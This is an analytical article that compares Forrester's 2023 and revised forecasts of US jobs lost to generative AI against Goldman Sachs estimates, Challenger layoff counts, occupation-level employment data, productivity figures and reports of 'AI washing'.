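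Goldman Sachs has raised its estimate. In August 2025 Joseph Briggs, who had worked on the 2023 paper, and Sarah Dong estimated that AI would displace 6% to 7% of US workers if employers adopted it widely, with a range of 3% to 14%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that by June 2026 Briggs's figure was about 9%, or 15 million workers over a decade. In October Briggs wrote that AI could displace up to 9% and that slower hiring could reduce employment by another 3%. Forrester has also raised its figure for generative AI, to 5.17 million jobs by 2030. Goldman Sachs's number is now about three times as large, though it still covers a longer period.

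Briggs's October note also gives a reason to doubt that job losses will be steady. Briggs found that, over several decades, companies mostly automated jobs when the economy slowed. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, held steady during expansions and fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If AI follows the same pattern, the number of jobs lost by 2030 will depend partly on whether a recession comes before then.

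## How the forecast has fared since 2023

Forrester replaced its 2023 forecast with a higher one in a report that Channel Dive dates to December 2025 and Forrester (2026) announced on 13 January. The firm now expects automation and AI to take 10.4 million US jobs, or 6.1%, by 2030. It attributes half of these losses, 5.17 million jobs, to generative AI, including AI agents, which use generative AI to carry out tasks with many steps. Forrester also expects AI to strongly influence 20% of jobs.

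### The old and new forecasts side by side

The figures marked "about" and the ratios in the last two rows are reconstructions from Forrester's published numbers.

| By 2030 | 2023 forecast | 2025 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to all automation and AI | 4.9%, about 7.9 million | 6.1%, 10.4 million |
| Lost to generative AI | 1.5%, 2.4 million | about 3.0%, 5.17 million |
| Lost to other automation | about 3.4%, about 5.5 million | about 3.1%, about 5.2 million |
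| Influenced | 6.9%, 11.08 million | 20%, about 34 million |
| Influenced jobs per job lost to generative AI | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Influenced jobs per job lost to all automation and AI | 1.4 | 3.3 |

Generative AI accounts for the whole increase in forecast job losses. Forrester expects slightly fewer losses from other automation than it did in 2023, though over a shorter period, since the new forecast starts in 2025. In its post about the revision, Forrester explains that companies can now build agents, or at least "agent-ish" systems, that are more accurate and solve specific problems. It adds that heavy investment in generative AI, including the failures, has taught companies how to get better results.

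Since 2023, Forrester's forecast of influenced jobs has grown faster than its forecast of job losses, whether one counts losses to generative AI alone or to all automation and AI. Its published ratios misleadingly suggest the opposite because they count different losses. In 2023 it reported 4.5 influenced jobs for every job lost to generative AI, and it now reports 3.25 for every job lost to any automation or AI.

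The "nearly fourfold" rise in influenced jobs, from the old 6.9% to the new 20%, is about threefold. The analysts may have first subtracted the 1.5% of jobs lost to generative AI from the 6.9%, leaving 5.4%, and 20% is 3.7 times that.

In its press release, *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate*, Forrester mistakenly describes the 10.4 million jobs as 6% of "total US job losses", while the release's subtitle and the blog post refer to 6% of *jobs*. If the 6% referred to losses, Americans would lose about 173 million jobs by 2030, more than all the jobs in Forrester's base. ITPro's *A new study claims AI will destroy 10.4 million roles* repeats the mistake. Channel Dive attributes all 10.4 million losses to generative and agentic AI, twice as many as Forrester attributes to them.

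### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

The most widely cited running count of jobs lost to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it counts the job cuts that US employers announce and groups them by the reason given. It first listed AI as a reason in May 2023, with 3,900 cuts (Shin, 2023, *The A.I. job culling has already begun*). In all of 2023, the firm counted 4,247 cuts attributed to AI. Forrester had forecast that AI would replace 90,000 jobs that year, about 21 times as many.

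The gap has narrowed since then. The table combines that count with later ones from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* and Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Only the first forecast figure is Forrester's. The others are based on an assumed growth in losses of 33% a year, the constant rate needed to reach a total of 2.4 million by 2030.

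| Year | 2023 forecast of jobs lost to generative AI | Announced cuts attributed to AI | Cuts as a share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 90,000 | 4,247 | 5% |
| 2024 | about 120,000 | 12,742 | 11% |
| 2025 | about 160,000 | 54,836 | 34% |
| 2026, to November | about 212,000 (full year) | 142,393 | 67% |
| Total | about 580,000 | 214,218 | 37% |

By this measure, Forrester's forecast was much too high at first but is now the right order of magnitude. If the forecast losses rose by the same number each year instead, the 2026 share would be about half. The revised forecast is much further from the count. Its 5.17 million losses, spread evenly over six years, would be about 860,000 a year, six times the number of job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026.

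Counts of announced job cuts can miss many of the jobs AI replaces. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that they leave out hiring freezes, vacancies that a company never advertises and teams that shrink as people leave. If a firm stops replacing its departing technical writers because software drafts the manuals, Challenger's count does not include the lost jobs.

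The same figures can also overstate how many jobs AI has replaced. Challenger records employers' explanations without checking them, and some announced cuts never happen. Others are years away. Procter & Gamble, which in November 2026 named AI among its reasons for cutting jobs, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Some companies cut staff to pay for AI, not because AI does the work. The monthly totals also vary more than the use of AI plausibly could. The total was a record 38,579 in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November.

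Lichtenberg reports an estimate of similar size that doesn't depend on employers' explanations. Economists at Goldman Sachs calculated that, as of June 2026, AI was reducing employment in affected industries by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month, or 132,000 a year. Because this is a net figure, the gross loss could be larger.

### What happened to the occupations

If occupational ratings like Forrester's can predict job losses, highly rated occupations should shrink more than others. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) tested two public sets of scores this way in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. Frey and Osborne's 2017 scores estimate the probability that computers could take over each occupation. Microsoft researchers used 200,000 conversations with the company's Copilot assistant to score how well AI could do each occupation's work. Broady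 and colleagues matched 70 occupations from the top and bottom of the Microsoft list with the 2017 scores, then compared official employment figures for 2019 and 2024.

Employment fell by an average of 3% in occupations with a high 2017 risk score and 6% in those with a moderate score, and rose by 8% in those with a low score. These averages give small occupations the same weight as large ones, so one outlier can shift them. Without fashion and other models, whose employment rose 131%, the high-risk average would also be a fall of about 6%. Employment fell in 21 of 36 high-risk occupations, 11 of 18 moderate-risk ones and 8 of 16 low-risk ones, so a high score was only a weak guide to whether an occupation would shrink.

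The occupations that Copilot handles best grew by 4% over the five years. Broady and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped these workers more than it replaced them. But most of the period came before companies could use ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022. In the final year, employment in these occupations fell by about 0.5%, while it rose by 2.4% in the occupations that Copilot handles worst. One would expect this pattern if AI had begun to replace workers, though a small change in one year could easily have other causes.

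The study also covers several of the jobs Forrester named in 2023:

| Occupation | Forrester's 2023 forecast | 2017 risk score | Copilot score | Employment, 2019 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | more likely lost | 0.89 | 0.38 | +9% |
| Proofreaders | more likely lost | 0.84 | 0.38 | −33% |
| Editors | reshaped | 0.055 | 0.37 | −1% |
| Writers and authors | reshaped | 0.038 | 0.45 | +4% |

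Frey and Osborne's scores divide these occupations exactly as Forrester did. The Copilot scores are nearly the same for technical writers and editors, which also matches Forrester's view that generative AI strongly influences both. Changes in employment only partly fit the forecast. The number of proofreading jobs fell by a third and the number of editing jobs hardly fell, as Forrester's split would suggest, but technical writers, Forrester's best-known example of a job at risk, gained more jobs than any other group in the table. This is a loose test because the changes are measured from 2019, and some happened before Forrester published its forecast. Technical writing could also have declined since 2024.

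Forrester's prediction that office and administrative jobs would make up nearly half of all losses has held up better. The study includes nine occupations officially classified in that group, and seven of them shrank, including customer service representatives (down 7%), telephone operators (down 17%) and statistical assistants (down 40%). Older technology could explain much of this, since companies were replacing switchboards and data clerks long before generative AI.

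The study's tables do not include programmers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected employment of software developers, a separate and larger occupation, to grow by 17.9% from 2023 to 2033. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, explain that AI could make software cheaper and so increase demand for it. The Bureau projected a 4.4% fall in employment of insurance claims adjusters, because AI can estimate damage from photographs. Insurers did announce a record 5,711 job cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). But the Bureau assumes that technology will change at its past pace, so its projections would miss a sudden acceleration.

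### The productivity argument

Gownder argues that mass replacement would show up in productivity statistics. If AI replaced a large share of workers and the economy produced as much as before, output per worker would have to jump. According to Visionary Marketing, Gownder relies on figures showing that US labour productivity grew by 2.7% a year from 1947 to 1973, by 1.8% in the current business cycle, and by 2.2% in the quarters since ChatGPT's release. The last figure is only slightly above the cycle's average, so there was no sign of a jump when Forrester revised its forecast.

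The productivity data are good evidence against an AI "job apocalypse", but they can't show whether Forrester's own forecasts are right. Under the 2023 forecast, generative AI would have replaced about 580,000 workers by the end of 2026, or 0.36% of the workforce. If their work still got done without them, this would have raised annual productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points. Productivity growth has been 0.4 points faster since ChatGPT's release than over the business cycle as a whole, so an effect this small could be present but undetectable.

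The job losses in the revised forecast would be easier to detect. If machines took over 6.1% of jobs with no loss of output, productivity would rise by about 6.5%, or a little over one percentage point a year. If productivity growth stays near 2% until 2030, that will be evidence against Forrester's forecast of 10.4 million lost jobs, unless something else slows productivity growth.

A single occupation can also collapse without affecting national productivity. Machovec and colleagues give the example of workers who developed photographs. Digital cameras helped cut their number from 86,300 in 2004 to 28,800 in 2014. The occupation shrank by two thirds, but this was a loss of only 57,500 jobs.

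### Layoffs that companies wrongly blame on AI

Forrester also argues that many "AI layoffs" are ordinary cost-cutting, and it calls blaming AI for them "AI washing". Its analysts often hear from clients whose chief executive has announced that AI will replace 20% of the staff. When the analysts ask whether the company has a tested AI system ready to do the work, nine times out of ten it does not. Gownder has seen companies cite AI when dismissing people, then hire a cheaper team in India three weeks later.

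The nine in ten figure describes clients who come to Forrester for help, not a random sample of companies, and a company with a working AI system has less reason to ask how to replace its staff. Visionary Marketing applies the figure to all companies that announce AI layoffs, which goes further than Forrester's post.

Still, some companies have reversed their cuts. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, cut its workforce by 40% and promoted a chatbot it said did the work of 700 customer service agents. It later began hiring human agents again because the quality of service had fallen. ITPro cites a survey by the software company Orgvue in which 38% of British business leaders had made staff redundant because of AI, and more than half of them later admitted acting too hastily. Forrester predicts that companies will quietly reverse over half of the layoffs they attribute to AI. If it is right,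 most of the cuts in Challenger's count will not last, and the 2023 forecast will look less accurate than the table suggests.

### Entry-level jobs and software work

The best evidence that AI is already replacing workers concerns people at the start of their careers. Patience (2026), in *AI Isn't Coming for Your Job Yet*, found no economy-wide shock in American or European data, but found an effect on entry-level jobs in the most exposed occupations, such as software. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment among young American tech workers has risen above the rate for tech workers as a whole. Goldman Sachs's economists also found that industries that use more AI tend to have weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment.

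Much of this job replacement happens without layoffs. Channel Dive quotes the head of a cybersecurity firm who said companies in the field would no longer put new graduates in security operations centres, where staff watch for attacks. Smaller IT service firms have automated basic technical support and now look for senior people. These employers are replacing jobs in Forrester's sense, but almost none of those jobs would appear in Challenger's count, so "AI washing" can't account for their loss.

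AI has also advanced fastest in programming, where Forrester first expected workers to keep their jobs. In 2023, Forrester listed programmers among the occupations that generative AI would reshape. Broady and colleagues cite Spotify's February 2026 announcement that its best developers had stopped writing code and now reviewed AI's code instead. They also cite an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that AI could automate nearly 75% of programming tasks. The Spotify developers still have jobs, so their example alone supports the 2023 forecast. But one developer who reviews AI's code may do work that once took several, and junior staff used to write much of the simpler code. In its 2026 press release, Forrester names software developers, junior staff and customer service representatives as the workers under most pressure.

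Other explanations are possible. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, warn that occupations exposed to AI also differ from others in how much employers over-hired during the pandemic, how easily people can do the work remotely and how much tariffs affect them. They add that lasting effects from such recent technology would probably take years to appear in the data. In Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, said that labour data did not show AI replacing workers en masse. A decline limited to junior jobs in a few occupations would fit both her statement and the 2023 forecast, which implies that about one US job in 280 would be gone by the end of 2026.

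### Did adoption wait for the legal and technical problems?

Forrester assumed in 2023 that job losses would start slowly while companies waited for answers about copyright, plagiarism and reliability. Companies did not wait for those answers before using the technology. Lichtenberg reports, from a Census Bureau survey, that 25% of US workplaces now use AI and another 28.2% expect to within six months. Publishing, which has a lot at stake in copyright disputes, is one of the heaviest users, at more than 60%. American courts have still not settled whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted work without permission.

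Companies also used the systems before they were reliable. The consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented academic citations and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. A similar failure followed in Canada, and both governments required refunds, according to Visionary Marketing.

The slow start in job losses therefore probably had more to do with the work of putting AI into practice. Gownder estimates that a company needs 18 to 24 months to set up a system that can do a dismissed worker's tasks, which would account for much of the delay. A firm that began when ChatGPT came out would have finished in the second half of 2024, shortly before employers began attributing more job cuts to AI. If setup time is the main reason, a court ruling on copyright would do little to speed up job losses, but agents that are easier to set up could speed them up a great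 deal.
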